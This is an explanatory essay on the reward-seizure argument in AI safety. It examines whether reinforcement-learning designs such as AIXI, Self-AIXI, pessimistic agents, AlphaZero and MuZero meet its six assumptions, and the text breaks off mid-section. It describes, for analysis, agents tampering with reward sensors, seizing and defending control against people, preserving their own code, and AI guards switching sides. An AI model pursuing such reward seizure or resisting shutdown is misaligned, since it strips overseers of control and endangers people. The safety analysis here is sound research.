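# Which AI agent designs the reward-seizure argument applies to

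## The reward-seizure argument and its six assumptions

The reward-seizure argument in AI safety concerns agents that learn by reinforcement, which means they learn from a number, called the reward, that measures their success. Some physical process has to produce the reward, such as a sensor, a program or a person at a keyboard. According to the argument, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes reward over a long period would take control of that process and then use every available resource to protect its control. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) derives this conclusion from six assumptions about how an agent forms hypotheses, plans and receives reward.

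A chess program, a robot that plans with a learned simulation of its surroundings, and a chatbot tuned on human ratings may all involve reinforcement learning, but they fit those assumptions to very different degrees, so the argument does not apply to them equally.

Reward seizure means taking lasting control of the process that delivers reward, and of the resources and people that could interfere with it. Reward tampering is broader and covers any inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that computes or delivers its reward. Older writing often uses "wireheading" loosely for obtaining reward by acting on the signal instead of doing the task. The worry predates 2022. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score, and adds that when a human provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce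 or harm that human.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the program that learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step of their interaction, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a reward and the next observation. An observation can contain much less than the environment's full state. For example, a robot's camera shows only one side of a room. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to what it does, and learning means improving that policy.

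The agent's aim is to maximize a sum of rewards over time, the return. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t onward is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + γ³·r(t+3) + …

The discount factor, γ, determines the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still affect its choices. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an "effective horizon" as the number of steps after which all the remaining rewards together can change the return by no more than a chosen tolerance. The paper multiplies the return by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range. Rewards from step H onward then add at most γ to the power H. For a tolerance of one per cent, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 44 steps, 0.99 gives 459, and 0.999 gives about 4,600. Raising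 the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the agent look about ten times as many steps ahead. The horizon in hours also depends on how long each step lasts.

Algorithms also differ in whether they predict the environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, divides them into model-based and model-free. A model-based planner uses a model to predict the results of various courses of action, compares the predicted returns and takes the course with the highest. A model-free method learns by trial and error either a policy directly or an estimate of the return that each action tends to bring. It then uses only that policy or estimate to choose actions, without predicting what would follow.

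It also matters where a planner's model comes from. For chess, programmers can give the agent code that computes the effect of every move. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that nobody has such a program for the real world. An agent that acts there has to learn its model, including how its actions lead to reward.

The usual formalism in reinforcement learning places the computation of reward outside the agent's control by definition. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this computation as external to the agent because it defines the task, and therefore as something the agent cannot change at will. This convention is harmless for a program that can only move chess pieces, but for an agent with a body or a network connection it becomes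 an empirical claim about wires, servers and people. The reward-seizure argument starts from the possibility that this claim is false.

### The box and the camera

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, gives a short version of the central thought experiment. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. The number is always correct, which sets aside the ordinary difficulty of measuring success. Operators who want an AI agent to improve the world point a camera at the box, run character-recognition software on the image and pass the resulting number to the agent as reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the number and picks actions that raise it.

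The example uses a camera instead of telling the agent in words to make the world better because, as Cohen said in the interview, a program for selecting actions has no obvious place for such an instruction. He had seen no convincing proposal for adding one, though he did not call it impossible. Chatbots now act on written instructions, but their training commonly includes reward as well, which people and machines have to deliver. A chain of physical links always connects what the designers care about to the number the agent receives.

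The agent might explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which reward equals the number that the box displays, or with a proximal model, in which reward equals the number that the camera sees. The names refer to distance from the agent's computation. In general, a distal model makes reward depend on the state of the world that the designers care about, while a proximal model makes it depend on a late step in the process that delivers reward to the agent. There are many proximal models, since reward could equally be the number that the character-recognition software sends down the wire, or the value that ends up in a memory cell.

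If the camera has always had a clear view, past data cannot distinguish the distal model from the proximal model. The distal model predicts that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts that it equals the number the camera sees. These numbers have always been the same, so both models predicted every past reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change the ratio of their probabilities, and more rewards of the same kind would not change it either. Any preference the agent has between the models comes from its prior assumptions.

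An experiment can distinguish the two models. Suppose that while the box displays 0.4, the agent puts a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera. The camera reads the 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal model predicted a reward of 0.4, so it is false.

The experiment's result was almost inevitable because reward depends on the last steps of the process that produces it, whatever the designers intended. Any test in which the camera's reading differs from the display will therefore be evidence against the hypothesis that reward depends on the display. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it refers to. The operators send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the operators were satisfied by sending the reward, and "no observation can refute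 that".

The argument can be made without the box. In an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter contrast a model in which reward is whatever someone types at a certain keyboard with one in which reward tracks how satisfied the operators are. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a camera that detects smiles and an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

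The versions that include people also show why it matters which model the agent ends up with. An agent convinced that reward tracks a person's satisfaction has a reason not to seize control, since the person would probably object. An agent convinced that reward is whatever reaches the sensor would treat that objection only as a threat to the sensor. Cohen concedes that an agent trying to raise the magic box's number might also gather power, to make sure that everything goes well. But it would use that power to raise the number, which by stipulation measures how good the world is.

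### Six assumptions

A sheet of paper in front of a camera is a long way from a catastrophe. The assumptions that cover the distance are, in substance, these:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, with an understanding of what information is worth and what it costs.
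3. It has no overwhelming prior bias toward the distal model and against the proximal one.
4. Experiments that would tell the two models apart are cheap.
5. For an agent with a rich enough set of actions, some route to control over its reward is probably available.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents in a contest, if winning is possible at all.

Assumptions 1 to 4 cover the argument up to the agent's experiment and its result, and assumptions 5 and 6 cover the rest, from that result to reward seizure.

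Cohen defends Assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To score well, the agent has to use its first attempts to work out what earns points in that game, and the rest to earn them. He thinks many difficult and valuable jobs share this structure. People can think of the camera hypothesis, so an agent that is at least as good as people at guessing where reward comes from will think of it too. Critics answer that reward shapes a trained agent without becoming something the agent pursues. Their objection is strongest against trained policies that do no explicit planning.

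Assumption 2 allows the agent to leave some hypotheses untested. The agent should test between two models if they are similarly plausible, the test takes little effort and a long future depends on the result. It should not test if it considers one model a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards count. For Cohen, it does not matter whether programmers write this kind of planning into the agent or a training process happens to produce it.

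Cohen insists that Assumption 2 can fail, because he has designed an agent for which it does. The pessimistic agent in the 2020 paper keeps a set of plausible models and judges each course of action by the worst outcome any of them predicts. A plain Bayesian agent would gain from trying to wirehead because it would learn which model is right. The benign model predicts that wireheading would displease the operators and earn little reward, so the pessimistic agent assigns wireheading that low value and doesn't try it. Cohen therefore claims only that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably satisfy Assumption 2 unless someone deliberately designs against it.

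Whether Assumption 3 holds depends as much on the setting as on the agent. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game and a physical register that records the result, and an agent that favors simpler hypotheses at all would never spend effort on the complicated one. But an agent whose work requires it to understand computers, cameras and buildings already has most of what the proximal model needs, so adding "and reward is what the camera sees" makes its model only slightly more complex.

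One of the interviewers suggests that training could supply the missing bias if the operators held up the sheet of paper themselves a few times, to teach the agent that such rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the operators would need some way to signal this, such as pressing a button, and that the agent could then keep the proximal model with a small amendment, that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He allows that many such interventions together might make the proximal model so much more complex than the distal one that the agent never considers it, and he would like to see people study this. This is one of the more promising gaps in the argument, and a designer could try to add such complexity on purpose.

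On Assumption 4, Cohen thinks a highly intelligent agent will usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward, except in environments that allow few actions or when the agent has a short horizon. A chess program with some twenty legal moves would struggle to test who or what is awarding its points. An agent that counts only its next few rewards gives up a large share of them to any experiment, so short horizons are a possible safeguard.

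Assumption 5 is harder to satisfy than it may seem. Fin, another of the interviewers, objects that an agent able to build defences against comets could surely alter a line of its own code instead, set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum, and leave the world alone. Cohen replies that people would notice and shut the machine down the next day. If reward is the content of a memory cell, one day at the maximum is a poor result compared with a permanent maximum, so the agent would have to secure the cell against everybody who might reset it. Any other visible misbehaviour short of full control would also get the agent switched off. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed, and he finds it plausible, though not likely, that agents advanced enough to do it are eighty years away. The assumption can also fail if engineers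 physically enclose the agent well enough that none of its actions can have effects outside.

Assumption 6 then determines the outcome when an agent seeks control and people try to stop it. Cohen thinks that if people used other AI systems as guards, the guards would change sides. Any guard that is much more capable than people and plans over the long term for reward would itself take control of its reward if it could, so the stronger agent would only have to offer maximal reward for everyone, forever, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. This step assumes that the guards also satisfy Assumptions 1 to 4. It does not apply to a guard that does not select its actions for long-run reward, such as a system that only imitates what a human guard would do.

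### Why protection has no natural limit

Once the agent has run its test, adopted the proximal model and gained control of the camera, Cohen and his co-authors expect it to keep using energy to protect the camera, because it can always make the camera a little safer. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The gain is only nine chances in ten million, but an agent that does nothing except maximize reward has no competing use for the energy. Unlike people, it has no intuitive sense that using energy is bad unless its designers find a way to give it one. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter name asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers to the camera, and conclude that people would compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth", with none left over for people to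 survive on. This reasoning requires a very exact and very far-sighted agent. It would fail if the agent stopped at "good enough", if its predictions were too coarse to register a difference of one in a million, or if its discount factor made the distant centuries negligible.

### Questions to put to a design

Assumptions 5 and 6 concern capability and environment more than architecture. The same planner may have no route to its reward machinery inside a sealed simulation but several once it has network access and a budget, and whether it would win a contest depends on who opposes it. Designs differ mainly in whether they meet Assumptions 1 to 4, which can be posed as questions about any system.

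The argument assumes that the agent represents where its reward comes from. An agent with no such representation has neither a distal nor a proximal model, so it has nothing to test. Even an agent that has one may have no room for doubt, as when programmers supply the rule that decides who has won. The algorithm's label does not settle whether an agent has such a representation. *General agents need world models*, a 2025 conference paper, says evidence is mounting that model-free agents may learn implicit models of their environment, and perhaps implicit planning too.

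Assumption 2 is that the agent chooses actions by comparing the reward it expects from different plans. A system could have an accurate account of how its reward arises and still fail to meet this assumption, if it acts from habits that training has reinforced and never makes the comparison. The signal doesn't have to be called reward. Cohen and colleagues frame their analysis around any advanced agent "with a learned goal planning in an unknown environment", and *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) finds the incentive to thwart human control in long-term planning agents generally.

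The horizon over which an agent chooses its actions affects how much reward it gives up by experimenting (Assumption 4) and how much it gains by protecting its reward. An agent that counts only the next hour of reward gains nothing from defenses that take a year to build. This horizon can be shorter than the span of experience the agent learns from. Cohen notes that an agent could learn from all its earlier episodes while selecting actions only for the reward in the present one.

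The argument also requires that the agent still receive reward at a time when it could act on it. The agent learns something from the sheet-of-paper experiment only if a reward follows. Many systems receive reward during training, when their actions may affect only a simulator, but none after deployment, when their actions affect the world. Such a system cannot run the experiment once deployed, although it may retain whatever it concluded in training. Cohen expects agents that receive no reward after deployment to be of limited use in settings where the goal becomes clear only along the way, which gives developers a reason to keep providing reward.

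## AIXI and other idealized Bayesian agents

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the 2022 argument, devised it. No computer can run AIXI, but each of its parts has an exact definition, so it is the easiest design to check against the six assumptions. It also fits them most closely.

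### The action rule

At step k, AIXI has a complete record of its past actions, observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, print the rule for its next action, a(k), which in slightly different notation is

a(k) = argmax[a(k)] Σ[o(k) r(k)] … max[a(m)] Σ[o(m) r(m)] (r(k) + … + r(m)) · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a(1)…a(m)) = o(1)r(1)…o(m)r(m)

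Each operator ranges over the quantity in its square brackets. Observations are o, rewards are r, and m is the last step that counts. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits.

The last part of the formula, W, measures how plausible a whole sequence of observations and rewards is, given a sequence of actions. Any program that takes in those actions and prints exactly those observations and rewards is a hypothesis about the environment, and it adds 2^(−ℓ(q)) to the sum. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so AIXI favors simple explanations. AIXI learns from experience by excluding any program that would have printed something different from what AIXI received at any past step. A program can represent chance events by storing the results of coin tosses in its later bits.

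The part of the formula to the left of the weights alternates between maximizing and averaging. AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at every future step, since it controls its actions, and uses the weights to average over the possible observations and rewards, which it does not control. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) calls this an expectimax expression. AIXI can base each action on what it has already observed, so it compares plans with branches, such as "hold the paper in front of the camera, go for the camera if the reward is 1, and otherwise go back to work". An agent committed to a fixed sequence of actions would gain nothing by running an experiment, because it could not use the result. The number of possible histories grows fast, reaching about a trillion after twenty steps with two actions and two possible responses at each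 step.

The step m is the horizon, after which rewards don't count, though other versions of the rule use a discount factor instead of a sharp cutoff. AIXI's definition doesn't require a long horizon. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) use this freedom in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* to design a boxed variant that counts only the rewards of its current episode.

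### Hypotheses, plans and program length

AIXI meets Assumption 1 by construction, because its hypotheses include every computable account of where reward comes from. One hypothesis is that reward is whatever someone types at a certain keyboard. Cohen and colleagues expect this hypothesis to eventually dominate AIXI's beliefs, because it is true. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it.

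Assumption 2, rational planning under uncertainty, also holds by construction. The agent alternates between maximizing and averaging to calculate the exact value of each plan, including the value of anything the agent would learn along the way.

The claim that the true hypothesis will dominate needs more support, because the distal model loses no weight while the camera has a clear view. AIXI must either produce an observation that counts against the distal model or wait for an accident to provide one, and it does not always explore enough. Aslanides and colleagues list this among AIXI's known flaws, along with its poor performance under badly chosen priors. If the prior wrongly predicts that a harmless experiment will be disastrous, AIXI will never try it and so won't learn that it is harmless.

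Fixing the flaw makes the agent less safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that an agent guaranteed to learn an optimal policy in general environments must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those it cannot undo. Such an agent would run the camera test whatever its prior.

For AIXI, whether Assumption 3 holds depends on program length. If the shortest proximal program is d bits longer than the shortest distal one, AIXI favors the distal model by roughly 2^d to 1 until an observation distinguishes them. Once both programs have to simulate computers, buildings and people, they differ only in the instruction for reading off the reward, and it is not obvious which instruction is shorter.

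Program length also depends on the choice of universal computer, U. A designer could in principle pick one on which distal programs are short and proximal ones long. To do this for a target such as human satisfaction, though, the designer would need a formal description of it, and people use reward largely because they lack one.

### When a test pays

To see how the prior and the horizon interact, suppose AIXI considers only two models. Ordinary work earns a reward of 0.7 per step under both. If the proximal model is true, controlling the signal would earn 1.0 per step. AIXI gives the proximal model a probability p of 0.01. Running a conclusive test means giving up one unit of reward, or about a step and a half of ordinary work.

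If the distal model passes the test, AIXI has lost one unit and goes back to work. If the proximal model passes, AIXI takes control and gains an extra 0.3 on each of the N steps that remain. The test is worth running when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

p × 0.3 × N > 1

If p is 0.01, N must exceed about 333, which is about five and a half minutes at one step per second. An agent with an afternoon of work ahead would therefore test the proximal model even if it thought the model was 99 per cent likely to be false.

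If the prior gives the proximal model a probability of 2^(−50), the same inequality requires about 3.75 × 10^15 steps, or roughly 119 million years at one step per second. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, so a difference in program length that is tiny compared with a simulation of the world would be enough to prevent the test in practice. This sensitivity also works against the designers, because a proximal program six characters shorter than its rival would make AIXI almost certain of the proximal model from the start. Nobody can measure these lengths for a realistic environment, so the case for Assumption 3 rests on intuition about what counts as simple.

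Discounting has the same effect as a shorter life. At a discount factor of 0.99, all the later steps together count for as much as 99 undiscounted ones, so the agent declines even the test with p = 0.01. At 0.999, they count for as much as 999, and the agent runs that test.

The example assumes that taking control always succeeds and sacrifices no reward, so Assumption 5 is relevant here. If a failed attempt got the agent switched off with no further reward, even an agent sure of the proximal model would try only if its chance of success were above 0.7. At a chance of 0.8, the expected gain shrinks to 0.1 per step, and the test is worthwhile only if more than 1,000 steps remain. Good security around the reward machinery therefore reduces both the chance of a takeover and the incentive to experiment.

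### The delusion box

The calculation assumes that control of the signal is worth having. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which agents would seek that control. The paper models the opportunity to take it as a delusion box, a mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs just before it receives them. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

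Ring and Orseau put four agents in this situation. All four plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they maximize and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent could do no better than full reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values. For an r̄ of 0.7 the threshold is about 0.77, far above the one per cent in the earlier calculation, because this bound assumes the worst case, in which an agent that tries to use a nonexistent box earns no reward from then on. An agent that can try once and return to work would act on a much smaller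 probability.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. Instead, it has a built-in test of whether its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It uses the box to produce the shortest run of observations that passes the test. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, the agent prefers the box even when the probability that faking works is only slightly above 2^(−7), which is less than one per cent. The argument therefore also applies to agents that have a fixed goal instead of a reward, if they can judge that goal only by what they observe.

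The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box print something monotonous.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It chooses actions whose results will rule out as many hypotheses about the environment as possible. It can learn from observations it wrote itself that the box exists, but not what the world behind the box is like. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. This recommendation is weaker than their analysis, because people would have no channel for directing such an agent to a task, and the agent would have reason to gather equipment and energy to run every informative experiment.

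The agents also differ in how much of the world they can still observe. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward. It can still observe the world, including anyone who approaches the box, so it remains able to defend what it has taken.

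Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and they assume that the agents have explored enough to assign the box whatever probability the argument needs. They therefore explain what an AIXI-like agent would do with a delusion box, but not whether it would find one.

### Self-AIXI and planning without search

AIXI searches every branch of its future before each action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that does almost none of this searching. It keeps AIXI's weighted collection of possible environments and adds a weighted collection of policies, which it uses to predict its own behavior. Policies that predicted its past actions well gain weight.

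Self-AIXI estimates the return from taking each available action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore maximizes only over the present action, whereas AIXI maximizes over the action at every step up to the horizon. Each choice is at least as good as the behavior Self-AIXI had predicted of itself. That choice then becomes part of the data it uses to predict its own behavior, so its predictions shift toward the improved behavior and its next estimates assume that improvement will continue.

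Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected return converges to AIXI's, when both are calculated from the agent's own beliefs about the environment. If seizing the reward signal would add a fixed amount to AIXI's expected return, the probability that Self-AIXI still forgoes that amount must shrink toward zero. The lack of a search procedure therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because learned estimates of return can store the results of planning that the agent never explicitly carries out.

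One of the theorem's conditions matters a great deal for reward seizure. Self-AIXI may fall short of the best possible return, and the condition limits how much larger this shortfall can be after an unusual action than after the agent's usual ones. The excess must be below 1/γ − 1, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is about 1% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999, so the condition is strictest for far-sighted agents.

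A takeover involves situations the agent has never been in, where its past behavior is a poor guide to what it would do next. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would go back to work after one step toward the camera, it sees no value in that step and doesn't take it. AIXI would evaluate the whole sequence of steps. The condition excludes agents that get stuck in this way. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies it apart from some exotic cases, but have not proved it. The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, and the result gives no rate of convergence.

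In a small experiment, Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two, so the idea has some practical relevance. Self-AIXI still compares actions by the reward it expects from them, though only for one step. The convergence result does not cover a system that acts from trained habit without making this comparison.

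### Objections to AIXI as a guide

Critics of the reward-seizure argument can accept all of this but deny that it matters for machines people can build. The simplest reason is that AIXI is uncomputable. Its sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine which will ever print the required output. Aslanides and colleagues describe AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behavior that nobody intended as practical algorithms.

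The best reply is that the argument requires very little of AIXI's power. It needs an agent that can think of the proximal model, judge whether a test is worth running and plan far enough ahead. The calculation with two models is short enough to do by hand, and Assumption 1 requires only that the agent's hypotheses be as good as a person's.

This reply defends the argument for highly capable agents, but it doesn't show that every program that approximates AIXI will behave like AIXI. Aslanides and colleagues built agents that move around a small grid and look for tiles that dispense reward. In one version, the agent already knows the map and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is, so on a ten-by-ten grid it has exactly 100 hypotheses. Covering every layout of even a six-by-six grid with two types of tile would take about 70 billion hypotheses, which was too many for them. The agent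 with 100 hypotheses plans roughly as AIXI does, but it fails Assumption 1 completely because none of its hypotheses concerns the memory cell where the computer stores the reward.

A deeper objection is that AIXI is defined as separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game through a controller and can't be harmed by anything on the screen. They call such agents "dualistic". A real machine is made of the same material as its surroundings, which can damage or change it. None of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Its plans can represent a hammer blow to its hardware only as a change in what it would observe afterwards.

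AIXI's definition alone does not settle whether it would protect its own computer, because the value it assigns to the computer's destruction depends on how rewards are scaled and how missing rewards are counted. Ebtekar and Cohen allow for environments in which observations stop, and they count each missing reward as zero. If real rewards lie between 0 and 1, destruction is then as bad as the worst possible stream of rewards. If they lie between −1 and 0, it is as good as the best possible stream.

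Much of the argument still holds despite this objection, because the camera, the wires and the operators are all outside the agent's computation. AIXI can represent them, test them and plan to control them without a model of itself. The objection applies mainly to the last part of the argument, where the agent defends its position against people who might switch it off.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. In the simple case they consider, the code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and collects no reward. The original agent can get full reward from the delusion box at every step as long as its code remains intact. The actions that maximize reward are therefore the same ones that preserve the code, so the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves like an agent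 whose only aim is to survive.

This reply is good but partial. The result concerns an agent that already knows its environment and whose code still runs on an infinitely fast machine outside that environment. It also does not address a problem Demski and Garrabrant would raise, that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world and so cannot hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. The usual theorems about AIXI assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, so they guarantee nothing about such an agent. The reward-seizure argument can do without those theorems, but then it must rely on the looser claim that a capable agent will reason approximately as AIXI does.

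The objection with the most practical weight is that, although AIXI would seize its reward, it is not the limit of any real training process. AIXI's rule includes an explicit instruction to maximize reward, whereas training on reward adjusts a neural network, and nothing guarantees that the adjusted network will contain a similar instruction.

Ebtekar and Cohen partly answer this objection by citing recent research that large neural networks are biased toward simple functions, and they suggest that AIXI is an idealization of this bias. If they are right, a capable network may form hypotheses much as AIXI does, which supports Assumption 1 and makes program length a reasonable stand-in for what the network finds plausible. However, a network with this bias need not maximize reward. It might learn a simple habit that earned reward in training and never represent reward at all. Self-AIXI is somewhat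 closer to a trained network, since it can approach AIXI's returns with hardly any search, but its rule also explicitly maximizes reward. The objection therefore still applies to extending AIXI's conclusions to trained policies in general. It is much weaker for systems whose programmers combine a learned model with a planner that maximizes predicted reward.

### Pessimistic Bayesian agents

Exact Bayesian reasoning does not by itself lead to reward seizure. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter's counterexample to Assumption 2, can have the same enormous range of hypotheses as AIXI. It bases its worst-case judgment on only the most probable models, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a parameter β.

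In the example with two models, the agent keeps both when β is 0.995. It therefore uses the distal model's value for the test, a loss of one unit, and prefers to work. Unlike AIXI, it makes the same decision whether 300 steps remain or 300 trillion.

The protection depends on the benign model staying in the set. If β were 0.95 and the agent assigned the proximal model a probability of 0.96, it would keep only that model and plan as AIXI does. A designer therefore has to set β high, which makes the agent timid about everything unfamiliar, including useful things.

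To compensate, Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst-case figure, or when that figure is zero. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls toward zero. They also prove that for any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set β so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will never be the first to make that event happen. The designers don't need to know how to specify the event. However, nobody could compute the agent's decisions in a realistic setting.

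Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent reaches a similar result more simply. It maximizes expected reward at almost every step. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected return drops to −1 or below.

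With L at 1,000, the test from the earlier example would offer an expected gain of 0.003 per remaining step. A probability of about three in a million that the test leads to a reward of −1,000 for ever would cancel that gain. A longer horizon does not make the experiment worthwhile, because the possible loss grows with the number of remaining steps just as the gain does. This agent plans as rationally as AIXI, but the design breaks Assumption 4 by making experiments look risky.

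The required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event that the agent should avoid, so the guarantee is harder to obtain for complicated dangers. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve things that its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen add a failure that would defeat the design altogether. The agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be powerless to stop the successor.

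## AlphaZero and MuZero: planners that search inside a game

AIXI compares courses of action by their expected reward. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, do something similar on real hardware. Before each move, they simulate what might follow and choose a move by its predicted result. Both play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at a superhuman level. Neither program threatens to seize its reward, which suggests that a strong search for reward is not enough to make an agent do so.

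### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Chess has about 10^47 possible positions (*Learning to Play*, 2026), so a program can examine only a tiny fraction of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero chooses which ones to examine. A neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search. It also returns a value that estimates the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

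The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations by simulating lines of play one at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, gets the network's value for it and updates the average value of every move along the path. After the search, which runs 800 simulations in training, the program favors the moves it simulated most often.

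A selection rule determines which moves a simulation follows. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the form that MuZero uses, which is similar to AlphaZero's. At each position, the program takes the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves from the position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

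Suppose the search has tried move A 90 times, with an average value of 0.60, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.50. The network assigned them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.73, so the next simulation tries B, even though its average value is lower. The search uses most of its simulations on good moves but keeps returning to those it has tried less often.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game as code. The search uses this code to compute the position after each simulated move, detect the end of a game and score the result. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the search uses this score instead of the network's estimate.

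The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. Training shifts the network's value estimates toward the games' actual results, and its move probabilities toward how often the search tried each move. Starting from random play, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that examined almost 900 times as many positions per second.

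### What MuZero learns for itself

Cohen suggested in the Hear This Idea interview that "optimal control" might describe AlphaZero better than "reinforcement learning", because the program already knows its environment. MuZero has to learn its environment. It replaces the code for the rules with three learned functions, h, g and f:

s(0) = h(observations so far)

r(k), s(k) = g(s(k−1), a(k))

p(k), v(k) = f(s(k))

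The function h turns what MuZero has observed into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. Given a hidden state and a possible action, g predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. From any hidden state, f predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero can then search by applying g repeatedly, without consulting the real game.

To train these functions, DeepMind replayed stretches of recorded play and compared the predictions for five steps ahead with what had happened. The training penalizes only errors in reward, value and policy, whereas many earlier world models also had to reproduce the observations, such as every pixel of the screen. MuZero's hidden state need not correspond to the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. It can omit anything that doesn't affect the three predictions.

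MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also did better than the previous best model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

### Why the search stays inside the game

AlphaZero compares plans by their predicted reward, which is the core of Assumption 2. It does not satisfy Assumption 1, because it forms no hypotheses about where reward comes from. Its programmers supplied a distal model, in which reward is the result of the game under the rules, and the program cannot represent an alternative.

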